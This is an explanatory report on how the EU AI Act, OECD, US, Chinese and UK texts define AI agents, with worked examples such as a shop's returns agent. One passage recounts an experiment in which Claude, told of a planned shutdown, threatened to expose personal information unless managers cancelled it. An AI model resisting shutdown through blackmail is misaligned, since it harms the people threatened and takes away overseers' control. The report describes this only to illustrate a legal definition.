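# How laws and standards define an AI agent, and which systems the definitions miss

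## What an AI agent consists of, and what a legal definition does

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, acting through tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a program that runs code. A chatbot only drafts an email, while an agent can also look up the address, attach the file and send the message.

Few binding laws define "AI agent". The European Union's AI Act, which covers AI across all sectors of the economy, does not define it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a help page for companies, notes that the term has no legal definition and that people use it loosely for different kinds of software. The GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, also found no universally agreed definition. The term "agentic AI" is even looser. The GAO uses it for AI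 that makes and adjusts plans when the user has not spelled out the actions, while the Commission notes that some people use it only for systems of several agents.

Most legal systems therefore deal with agents through broader or older terms. The main ones are "AI system", "automated decision" (a decision that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement) and "electronic agent" (the term in US electronic-commerce law for a program that acts without a person reviewing each action). Whether a law covers a particular agent depends on which term the law uses and which of the agent's parts that term describes.

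### The parts of an agent

In the GAO's customer service example, a generative AI chatbot can answer a question about an order, while an agent can work with other software to process the return. Suppose an online shop runs such an agent, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked.

A program on a server receives the message. It passes the message to a language model, along with the shop's standing instructions and a list of tools the model may request: look up an order, issue a refund, book a courier. The model returns text. If the text is in the agreed format for a tool request, such as a lookup of order 4471, the program runs the lookup, adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back to the model. The model may then request a £30 refund, which the program forwards to the payment company. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message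 to the customer or the program reaches its step limit. Engineers call the program that runs this loop a scaffold or harness. The GAO describes the cycle more abstractly, as sensing, processing and acting, and its description also covers self-driving vehicles, which don't need a language model.

The agent also has a memory and a set of permissions. Memory is stored data, such as last month's complaint from the same customer. The harness retrieves this data and adds it to the model's input, because the model itself retains nothing between calls. Permissions limit what the tools can do. For instance, they might allow refunds up to £50 but block access to staff records. The operator is the person or firm that sets the agent's goal, pays the bills and can switch the agent off.

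The model has no direct access to the shop's money. It produces text, which the harness turns into an action. Developers train models to use tools well, but the same model can run an ordinary chatbot or an agent with a company's bank details. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) states that, for banks and insurers, an agent's implications depend on its access and the controls around its actions, as well as on the model's capability. If the shop raises the refund limit from £50 to £5,000, the agent can do a hundred times as much damage in a single step, even though the model is the same.

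Each part may come from a different company. The shop might rent the model from a developer in California, buy the harness from a software vendor in Berlin, keep the memory in a cloud company's database and connect to tools that belong to a payment processor and a courier. One of the shop's employees sets the permissions. Each company then knows only part of how the agent works. The developer may not know that its model issues refunds. The shop cannot inspect the model, and the payment processor sees only a refund instruction with valid credentials. If the agent refunds a fraudster, the fault may lie in any one of these parts or only in their combination.

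Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, advises that deploying an agent concentrates legal accountability on the deployer, here the shop, rather than transferring it to the agent. That matches whom the customer will complain to, but the deployer is often the party that can see the least of the model, which is one reason some laws put separate duties on companies further up the supply chain.

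### What a definition decides

A legal definition determines who has duties. The AI Act assigns duties by role, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the roles as providers, deployers, importers and distributors. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses a system professionally. If the Berlin vendor sells a finished returns assistant under its own brand, the vendor is the provider and the shop is the deployer. If the shop assembles the same assistant from parts and runs it under the shop's name, the shop becomes the provider, the role with most of the Act's duties for AI systems.

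A legal definition also determines what a regulator must prove. To fine the shop, an authority generally has to show that the shop's system meets every element of the definition, and some elements are much harder to prove than others. Anyone can show that a returns assistant is software. To show that it acted without human involvement, the authority needs the shop's logs and perhaps testimony from the staff. If the definition depends on how much computing power was used to train the model, the evidence is held by a developer that may be in another country.

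A firm can try to avoid a law by changing whatever a regulator must prove. If a law covers refunds that software issues without human approval, a shop can pay someone to click "approve" four hundred times an hour, too fast to check each refund. If a law covers systems that a vendor sells for a listed purpose, the vendor can remove that purpose from its sales material. Legislators may welcome some of these changes, since they probably wanted an employee to really check the refunds. The definition fails when a firm can change the element a regulator must prove without reducing the danger.

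Lawyers call a definition under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that the law's purpose requires it to cover, and over-inclusive when it covers cases that the purpose does not require. The stock example in legal theory is a ban on vehicles in a park. Suppose a town bans "motor vehicles" to protect walkers from collisions. The ban is under-inclusive because a racing cyclist may still ride through at 40 km/h, and over-inclusive because it keeps out a motorised wheelchair moving at walking pace. A ban on anything moving faster than 10 km/h would fit the purpose more closely, but it would also cover joggers, the warden would need a speed gun to enforce it, and cyclists could evade it by slowing down whenever the warden was in sight. Definitions of AI agents involve the same trade-off. A word such as "autonomous" corresponds fairly well to the danger but is hard to measure, whereas a number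 that an inspector can check may have little to do with the danger.

A system can meet a law's definition and still fall outside the law, because statutes have separate scope provisions that set which systems, people and activities they cover. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it does not impose a deployer's duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal activities. Scope provisions can also extend a law's reach. According to Chambers, the Act applies to organisations anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market, so a vendor that moves from Berlin to Boston is still covered if it sells to the same customers. Start dates matter as much, because a regulator cannot enforce a duty in 2026 if it begins in 2027.

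### Which texts bind

The texts that define or describe agents differ in what happens to a firm that ignores them. A firm that breaks a statute or a binding regulation risks penalties. A legislature passes a statute, and courts enforce it. The AI Act counts as a statute even though its official title is "Regulation", because an EU regulation is a law that applies directly in every member state. In most other countries, a regulation is a set of binding rules that a ministry or agency issues under powers from a statute. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which seven government departments issued jointly, are a regulation in this second sense.

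Official guidelines set out how an authority reads the law. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a client note from the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes two sets of draft guidelines that the Commission issued in 2026, one on which AI systems count as high-risk and one on transparency. Guidelines do not bind courts, so a company may argue that the Commission has misread the Act, though few will want to be the first to test this in court. The Commission's help page on agents has less authority than the guidelines. On that page, the Commission says directly that the Act's existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents, but it calls its own considerations "only preliminary at this stage".

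A government issues a policy opinion to tell ministries or legislators what it wants done. Examples are China's policy document of May 2026, which defines an "intelligent agent" (智能体), and the legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026. Neither binds companies the way a statute does, but such documents often indicate what binding rules will contain.

Standards are voluntary unless something else gives them force. The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, remains voluntary, according to Chambers. The EU's harmonised standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write, have more legal force because a firm that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement of the AI Act. These standards are late, and the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a comparison of the EU, the US and China up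 to April 2026, reported that the standards bodies were unlikely to finish before late 2026. It also reported that the Commission could adopt its own "common specifications" in the meantime.

Regulators' discussion papers have the least legal force. The Dubai authority states that the suggestions in its paper "do not create, change, or signal supervisory requirements". A March 2026 foresight paper on agentic AI from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of four UK regulators, also imposes no duties. Yet a firm will often find a detailed account of what an agent is in unenforceable texts like these. The Forum's paper, for example, distinguishes five levels of autonomy in agents, while the AI Act distinguishes none.

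### Where the law stands in December 2026

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the "AI Omnibus"), delayed parts of the timetable. According to the National Law Review, it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow establishment of national authorities. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the general application date of 2 August 2026 stayed in place, except for provisions with their own dates. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, sets out the obligations that began in December 2026.

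| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; AI literacy rules |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, including one on non-consensual intimate imagery; transparency duties for generators of synthetic content already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
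| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery |

The transparency rules therefore already apply to the shop's returns agent, because it talks to customers. Its designers must also comply with the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which the Commission singles out as relevant to agents. The high-risk duties will not apply to agents that screen job applicants until December 2027.

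**United States.** Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, but some states have passed their own AI laws. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) describes state measures on chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and developers' duties to prevent catastrophes. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to mitigate risks, is among the best known. According to the University of Turku comparison, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 requires the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considers "onerous" and directs a new litigation task force under the Attorney General to challenge them. An executive order does not itself repeal a state statute, and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports EPIC's view that neither a president nor an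 agency can do so.

The White House framework of March 2026 asks Congress to do it instead. According to the University of Turku comparison, states would keep their authority over consumer protection and procurement but could no longer regulate the development of models or hold developers liable for misuse by third parties. Authority over an agent would therefore be divided, since a state could still act on how the shop treats its customers, while the model would be a federal matter. Congress has not enacted the plan. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, although a federal standard is possible once Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

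China regulates AI in layers, which the University of Turku comparison describes. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, brought AI into national law for the first time. Below it are binding measures on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative services and, since September 2025, the labelling of AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads this work together with other ministries. A trial guideline that ten departments issued in April 2026 requires expert ethics review of high-risk activities, including autonomous decisions in safety-critical areas, a category that would cover some agents. China also had more than 50 AI standards by early 2026. An agent's operator may have to comply with several of these texts at once, because each covers a function and a single agent can perform many.

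The United Kingdom has no single AI statute. It relies on existing laws and regulators for data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), which quotes a government spokesperson who would not assume that this framework "will always be sufficient". The four regulators behind the March discussion paper think agents already fall within these laws.

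Ministers have since addressed agents directly. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the minister for AI announced plans for how government should respond when agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026). A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Narayan's statement uses "AI agents" and "agentic AI" without defining either. An emergency plan can work without a definition, but if the secondary legislation requires companies to report incidents involving agents, they will need to know which of their systems count.

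A broader statute looks unlikely for now. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reported that the country has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, the most capable models. It added that the AI Security Institute, which tests these models, is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law, arguing that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models as a result (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). A British regulator with a complaint about the returns agent would have to bring it under consumer or data protection law, and prove what those laws require.

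## "AI system": the broad definition that covers agents without naming them

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to an "AI system", so an authority that wants to act against the shop's returns agent must first show that the agent is one. Article 3(1) defines the term by how a system arrives at its results and does not mention planning, tools or multi-step tasks. Roughly, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect the world around it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the exact wording into seven elements.

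### The seven elements

"Machine-based" excludes no software. The Commission reads it widely enough to include quantum computers and even biological systems, provided that they compute.

The Act's autonomy requirement doesn't separate agents from other AI, because any level above zero satisfies it. A system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission concludes that this wording excludes only systems designed to run entirely under manual control. A program into which a person types every input still qualifies if it generates an output that nobody specified exactly. A spam filter therefore meets the requirement, and so does an agent that works unattended for two days. The level of autonomy matters later, when the provider of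 a riskier system decides what human oversight to build in.

The third element is that the system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a system that never changes after release also qualifies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, counts accumulated memory as adaptiveness, while recital 12 refers to self-learning. The returns agent is an AI system whether or not it "adapts" when the harness retrieves a customer's last complaint.

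The system must also have "explicit or implicit objectives". A developer encodes an explicit objective, for example as a function to minimise. An implicit objective is one that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour. Almost any useful program has one or the other. The Commission distinguishes objectives from the "intended purpose", which is the use the provider has in mind. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions accurately and the intended purpose of helping one department with its work. The intended purpose largely determines whether a system is high-risk, but it is not part of the definition in Article 3(1), so a vendor can't avoid the definition by rewriting its sales material.

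The last two elements are that the system generates outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and that these "can influence physical or virtual environments". Even a spreadsheet that totals a column produces an output that somebody may act on. Since the Commission counts data flows and software ecosystems as virtual environments, almost any connected program meets both elements. It is less clear whether an agent's actions count as outputs, a question that a member of the European Parliament raised in 2025.

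### Inference and the excluded categories

The remaining element, inference, excludes nearly all the systems that fall outside the definition. Recital 12 distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and from systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The law firm Linklaters also considers inference arguably the key element. The recital names two kinds of technique that enable inference. Machine learning systems learn from data how to achieve an objective. Logic- and knowledge-based systems reason from facts and rules that people have encoded, as early medical expert systems did when they drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

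The Commission uses language models as an example of the first family, so any agent that runs on a language model meets the element. To prove this, an authority may need little more than the shop's bill from the model's developer.

The Commission also describes four groups of software that fall outside the definition, although some of them can "infer in a narrow manner":

- **Aids to mathematical optimisation**, such as a machine-learning model that speeds up a weather simulation by approximating turbulence.
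- **Basic data processing**, such as a database filter, a sales dashboard or a spreadsheet without AI functions.
- **Classical heuristics**, meaning hand-written methods for finding a good enough answer quickly, such as those in a traditional chess program.
- **Simple prediction**, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The Commission excludes these groups for different reasons. A database filter falls outside the definition because it involves no learning, reasoning or modelling. The weather model does learn, but it is excluded because it only makes an established calculation faster. Simple predictors may use machine learning, but the Commission leaves them out because a basic statistical rule could perform as well. It also suggests that many years of established use may indicate that a system only does basic data processing.

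Two members of the European Parliament, Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn, asked in November 2024 how AI systems differ from simple statistical procedures. Table.Media's *What is an AI system?* (2025) reported that the Commission's reply left many questions open. The guidelines give more examples but no general rule, and the Commission ends them by saying that an exhaustive list is impossible. The Commission still relied on them in July 2026, when it excluded out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

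A broad definition adds little burden for most companies. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, because the duties apply only to certain practices and uses. Excluding a program from the definition has a larger effect, because none of the Act's rules for AI systems, including the prohibitions, then apply to it.

### Three borderline programs

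An accounts department uses software that checks an inbox for invoices. A language model extracts the supplier, amount and due date from each one. Following fixed rules, the software then pays the invoice if the supplier is on an approved list and the amount is under €500, and otherwise forwards it to a manager. The software is not an agent in the ordinary sense, because an employee fixed the order of the steps in advance.

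The workflow is very probably still an AI system. The exclusion for basic data processing covers only systems that use no AI techniques, and this one uses a language model. Article 3(1) has no rule for where one system ends and the next begins, so the vendor could argue that only the reading step is an AI system and that ordinary software makes the payment. But the Commission says that a recommendation becomes a decision when software applies it automatically, and the same reasoning fits an extracted amount that triggers a payment. The better view is that the whole workflow is one AI system. On that view, the definition treats it the same as the returns agent, which chooses its own steps.

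A trading program might buy a share whenever the price falls 2% below its twenty-day average and sell when the price recovers. A programmer chose both numbers. The program controls real money and may trade all day with nobody watching, so in everyday terms it is at least as autonomous as the invoice workflow. But it falls outside Article 3(1) because it follows rules that people wrote, and the definition requires inference however autonomous the system is.

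Whether the definition is too narrow depends on the harm. Omitting rule-based trading programs may matter little, because EU financial law has separate rules for algorithmic trading. It would matter more if the definition omitted a rule-based program that cut off tenants' heating when they fell behind on rent, since the AI Act's aims include protecting health and fundamental rights.

Suppose a second trading firm trains a model on past prices, arrives at the same two numbers and writes them into identical code. The Commission interprets "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the phase when a developer builds the system, so the second program could be an AI system and the first could not, although both would place the same orders. The second firm might still argue that its program is only a simple predictor. An inspector who could see only the running programs couldn't tell them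 apart and would need records of how each firm developed its program.

Coding agents complicate this further. Nannini and colleagues describe agents that take a task description, write the code, test it and add it to a company's software. If such an agent wrote the trading rules, natural persons did not "solely" define them. The finished program must still infer something to be an AI system, but an authority could use the agent's role, together with the Commission's emphasis on the building phase, to argue that the program qualifies. If courts accepted that argument, much ordinary new software would count as AI, which the legislators almost certainly did not intend.

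The hardest of the three cases is a classical planner, a type of program much older than language models. A warehouse operator might give the planner a goal, the current state of the warehouse, and a list of possible actions (lift a pallet, open a gate, drive to bay 6) with the conditions and effects of each. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, then sends the commands to automated forklifts. It learns nothing from data, but unlike an ordinary chatbot, it works out several steps towards a goal and carries them out.

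The guidelines support both answers. In one passage, the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that count as AI. In another, it excludes classical heuristics, such as a chess program that uses minimax. But minimax is also a search method. The program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions with a formula, and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. The Commission points out that the chess program needs no prior learning from data, but neither do the expert systems that the Commission counts as AI.

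Recital 12 carries more weight than the guidelines because it is part of the Act. It includes approaches that infer from a "symbolic representation of the task to be solved". The planner's list of actions, conditions and effects is such a representation, so the planner should count as an AI system. A vendor that disagrees can cite the Commission's chess example, and until the Court of Justice rules, an authority that fines the vendor risks having the fine overturned.

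### The OECD's definition and three American ones

The EU took most of its wording from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which revised its definition of an AI system in 2023. Several American definitions also resemble the OECD's. The federal definition in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* (2021) follows an older OECD version. California added its general definition of artificial intelligence to section 11546.45.5 of its Government Code in 2024. The definition in the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Chapter 551. General Provisions* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026.

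| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3(1) | Explicit or implicit | Required, at "varying levels" | Open list: predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | A separate sentence notes that systems differ in it | Same open list |
| US federal, § 9401(3) | "Human-defined" | Not mentioned | Closed list: predictions, recommendations, decisions |
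| California, § 11546.45.5 | Explicit or implicit | The system "varies in its level of autonomy" | Any output that can influence an environment |
| Texas, § 551.001 | Explicit or implicit | Not mentioned | Same open list as the EU |

The Texas definition leaves out autonomy, but it is hard to think of a system that it covers only because of that omission. This suggests that the autonomy element excludes few systems, if any, from the EU definition. A system that infers how to generate its outputs is not under full manual control, and the Commission says that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand". California's phrase is slightly odd, since a single system with a fixed level of autonomy doesn't "vary". A defendant could argue that such a system falls outside the definition, but the OECD's sentence about "different AI systems" shows that the variation is between systems.

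Texas law probably reaches further than the AI Act, because the EU's exclusion of simpler software depends on recital 12 and the guidelines, and Texas has neither. The Texas legislature also told courts that the law "shall be broadly construed" to promote its purposes, which include protecting people from foreseeable risks of AI. A Texas court would have to decide from the word "infers" alone whether the chess program or the warehouse planner is an AI system, and it could easily include both.

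Unlike the others, the federal definition raises a problem for agents that set their own objectives, because it covers a system that can make decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". If the shop tells its agent to settle complaints for less than £50 each, the agent may start by trying to get a delivery photo from the courier. The agent set that sub-goal itself, but it still meets that requirement because a person set the objective that the sub-goal serves.

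The same holds when nobody would have approved the sub-goal. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic placed its model Claude in a simulated company with access to internal emails. The researchers gave Claude a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that managers planned to shut Claude down. Claude reasoned that it could not advance its goal while offline, and it threatened to disclose personal information from the emails unless the managers cancelled the shutdown. Although nobody had told Claude to stay online, it would still meet the federal definition because the competitiveness goal came from people.

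The phrase "human-defined" causes difficulty only where no person set the original objective. If one agent gives a task to another, a court could usually trace the task back to a person. But training may also leave a system with a tendency that nobody chose, and its developer could then argue that the system is not "artificial intelligence" because its goals are not human-defined. A safety law would then be weakest where the developer had least control. The words "explicit or implicit objectives" prevent this. The Commission says that implicit objectives may arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its environment.

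Congress wrote the definition in section 9401 for a statute on federal AI research and coordination, and Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 adopted it for a policy of removing barriers to AI development. Neither the statute nor the order gives the shop any duties. The definition would become important if Congress used it in a law to override state AI rules. States would then keep their powers over any system the definition left out, so a narrow definition would favour them.

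### Whether every agent is an AI system

In September 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how the Act would apply to agents and whether it planned a dedicated strategy for them (Bertuzzi, 2025, *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*, MLex). Henna Virkkunen, the digital policy commissioner, replied with "preliminary observations". These left Lagodinsky unsatisfied, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. He asked for clarification and warned that the current definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions.

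On its help page, the Commission treats the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model as sufficient to cover agents. It writes that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model, and will be an AI system because it will "usually" have some form of interface. The interface matters because, under recital 97, a model becomes a system only when further components are added. The Commission says only "typically" because the term "AI agent" is so loose.

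An agent without a general-purpose model can still be an AI system. For example, the Act's rules for systems apply to a trading agent trained only on market data, although the rules for general-purpose models do not. An agent without a user interface, such as one that runs overnight on a server, is also an AI system, because recital 97 mentions a user interface only as an example of an added component, and a harness with tools is surely another. The exceptions implied by "typically" are therefore mostly software that does not infer, such as a rule-based trading program that its seller markets as an "agent", and bare models that developers describe as "agentic".

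Legal scholars differ in the same way. Gardhouse and colleagues write that "most" agents are AI systems, whereas Nannini and colleagues find that an agent satisfies every element of Article 3(1). But Nannini and colleagues define an agent as an AI system with additional features, such as planning and tool use, so their conclusion is partly built into their definition. If "agent" is used in its everyday sense, the conclusion has to allow for exceptions.

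Virkkunen again qualified her position in April 2026, saying that the Act covers agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems, according to Bertuzzi (2026). The Commission was more direct in its July 2026 transparency guidelines, where it states that the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI covers agents that can interact with people while making bookings, negotiating contracts or buying things. Since that duty applies only to AI systems, the Commission has now treated agents as AI systems in formal guidelines as well as on a help page.

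### Whether an action is an output

Lagodinsky's warning has some basis in the text. Article 3(1) lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, but not actions. On a narrow reading, all four are information, and the effect on the environment follows from them. When the returns agent refunds £30, the output is the model's request for a refund, which the harness and the payment company then carry out. The Commission gives this reading some support when it says that outputs "belong to four broad categories".

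Alan Chan, a researcher at the institute GovAI, defends the broad reading in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* (2025). He argues that an action is a "decision" that can influence an environment, since a purchase, for example, changes a bank balance and leads to a delivery. He says the words "such as" also make the list of outputs open-ended, so an output is anything the system infers how to generate. He adds that agents often represent their digital actions as text, which is content in any case.

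The Commission's account of the four categories mostly supports Chan. It defines a decision as a conclusion or choice that a system makes, in a fully automated process that produces an outcome in the system's surroundings. A refund that the agent issues alone fits this well. If an employee must approve the refund first, the agent has produced a recommendation, which is also on the list. Small intermediate steps, such as moving a cursor or requesting a page, fit less well, because nobody would naturally call them decisions. To include them, Chan has to rely on the words "such as", which leave the list open, and he accepts that this reading has no obvious limit. Under it, the raw probabilities that a model calculates for each next word would also count as outputs.

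Lagodinsky's doubt doesn't take agents built on language models outside the Act, because they are AI systems on either reading. Article 3(1) requires a system to generate some output that can influence an environment, and the text of a tool request is enough. Even on the narrow reading, an agent that produced only refund requests would be an AI system.

How broadly "output" is read affects later rules in the Act that use the word. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must ensure that the outputs carry a machine-readable mark. Chan concludes that agents' web requests and browser actions probably need such a mark too, so that a social network could tell when an agent rather than a person had liked a political post. If "output" covered only content, an agent's written comment would need a mark but its "like" would not. The Commission's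 transparency guidelines, adopted after Chan wrote, refer to output as "including any type of content or actions". This supports his conclusion, although the phrase comes from the explanation of a different duty, to inform people that they are interacting with AI.

The Act's territorial reach also depends on what "output" means. A provider outside the EU is subject to the Act if its system's output is used in the Union, although the Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough. Suppose a company in Boston runs an AI travel agent for American customers, and the agent regularly cancels and rebooks rooms through the websites of hotels in Lisbon. If a cancellation is an output, the hotels receive it, and Portugal's authority can argue that the Act applies. If only text and other information count, the company can argue that its system's output went only to customers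 in the United States.

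## Two texts that define an agent by what it can do: China and California

Article 3(1) of the AI Act covers agents without naming them. In 2026 China's government and a California senator instead named agents and listed what a system must be able to do to count as one. China's list is in a policy document that three national agencies issued in May. California's was in a bill, SB 1106, which stalled in August. Such a list looks easier to apply than a word like "autonomous", because an inspector can check each ability separately, but it is hard to classify a system that lacks only one of the abilities or has one only in a weak form.

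### China's five capabilities

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's economic planning agency and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The Opinions define agents (智能体) as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

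The shop's returns agent easily fits the definition. It reads the customer's message, keeps a record of the conversation, chooses between a refund and a replacement, exchanges messages with the customer and the payment company, and issues the refund.

The definition leaves out several things that engineers associate with agents: a goal, a sequence of steps, a language model and a minimum level of autonomy. A learning thermostat therefore arguably qualifies, since it senses the temperature, remembers when the family gets up, decides when to heat, takes instructions from a phone and switches on the boiler. The three agencies may not object to such a broad definition, because it does little harm in a document that is largely about promoting an industry. They also use the word "agent" for cleaning and warehouse robots, as the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for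 AI agents* shows.

The government has a reason to count many systems as agents. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official places the document under the national "AI+" policy, which aims for adoption of smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027. The official also cites safety, because agents' high autonomy and high permissions bring risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The definition includes autonomy but not permissions, so it applies equally to an agent that can only read a calendar and one that can empty a bank account.

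### A coding agent with no lasting memory

Suppose an engineer at a software company gives a coding agent a bug report. The agent reads the code, edits three files, runs the tests, fixes what failed and submits the change. The harness then deletes the whole record, so the agent starts on the next report with no record of the earlier work. This agent perceives, decides, interacts and executes, but it lacks the remaining capability, memory, if that means lasting memory.

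A system must have every capability on the list to meet the definition. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, prints the Chinese original beside a translation. The original joins the last two items with "and" (与) and has no phrase such as "one or more of". A system with no memory of any kind therefore falls outside the definition.

But the coding agent does have a memory while it works, because it couldn't repair a failed test without a record of which test had failed. The wording suggests that this is enough to meet the definition, which uses the general word for memory (记忆). A few paragraphs later, the agencies use the narrower term "long-term memory" (长期记忆) when they call for research on it, and they treat it as something developers still need to improve.

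A technical standard from June 2026, five weeks after the Opinions, supports the same answer. *智能体构建技术要求* (2026), from the Beijing smart-city industry alliance 中关村智慧城市产业技术创新战略联盟, adopts the five capabilities and divides memory into long-term and short-term. Long-term memory stores specialist and general knowledge. Short-term memory holds the context of a single task, which the system usually clears when the task ends. The coding agent has short-term memory.

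The same standard requires both kinds of memory, including persistent storage that the agent can search and update. The coding agent would have "memory" as the standard uses the word but still fail its requirements. The general programming knowledge in the language model's parameters probably wouldn't meet them, because the alliance also wants stored knowledge to be classified, checked for conflicts and marked when out of date, which fits a database much better than a trained model.

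Other Chinese definitions give memory a smaller role or leave it out. The smart-city standard also includes a second definition, taken from a 2024 telecoms standard, which describes an agent as an entity that senses its environment, acts on it and gradually forms its own plans for future changes. *基于大模型的智能体应用场景能力要求* (2025), a standard from the Internet Society of China (中国互联网协会), defines an agent as an entity that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to reach specific goals. The standard mentions memory only in an explanatory note and in a later list of functions. That list requires an agent to store and retrieve past interactions, but only recommends separate short-term and long-term stores. The coding agent meets the standard's definition whether or not it counts as having memory, and the thermostat probably does too.

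The question would matter more if a ministry attached duties to the May definition and read "memory" as lasting memory. A vendor could then avoid the duties by having the harness wipe its records after every task. The agent could still delete a customer's database, and investigators might have fewer records of how it happened.

### The Chinese words for "agent"

Chinese writers were still using several words for "agent" shortly before the Opinions appeared. The *Lexicon* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, sorts them into two groups. One group uses 代理 (dàilǐ), which means a representative or proxy and is also the Civil Code's word for legal agency. The other includes 智能体 (zhìnéngtǐ), literally an "intelligent entity", which emphasises the system's independence. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research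 institute under MIIT, had used both, and in one report added the English word "agent" in brackets for clarity.

The agencies chose the word 智能体 in May 2026, and their definition fits it, since none of the five capabilities involves acting on anyone's behalf. A definition built on 代理 would have raised the question of whom the system represents, and it might have excluded a program that no longer served anyone.

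Consumer apps already used the chosen word for something else. On Doubao and Qwen, the chatbot apps of ByteDance and Alibaba, an "agent" could be a character that a user had customised for conversation, with a name and a personality but not necessarily any ability to act. This second meaning later caused confusion about when the Opinions took effect.

### Three classes of decision and two groups of uses

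The Opinions divide an agent's decisions into those reserved to the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The agent must also stay within what the user has authorised.

The agencies call for clear boundaries but do not say which class any particular action belongs to. Geopolitechs lists some of the questions this leaves to companies and later rules, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, email customers or approve loans.

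It is also unclear who the "user" is. If the returns agent's user is the customer, the customer would have the final say over refunds, which no shop would accept. If the user is the shop, the customer has no right under this passage to know that software decided the claim. The natural solution is to treat the shop as the user for payments and the customer as the user for the customer's own account and data, but the text doesn't make that distinction. The timing of the "final say" is unclear too. A shop can stop a refund before the agent sends it but may not be able to recover the money afterwards, so a right to overrule the agent is of little use unless the shop can exercise it in time.

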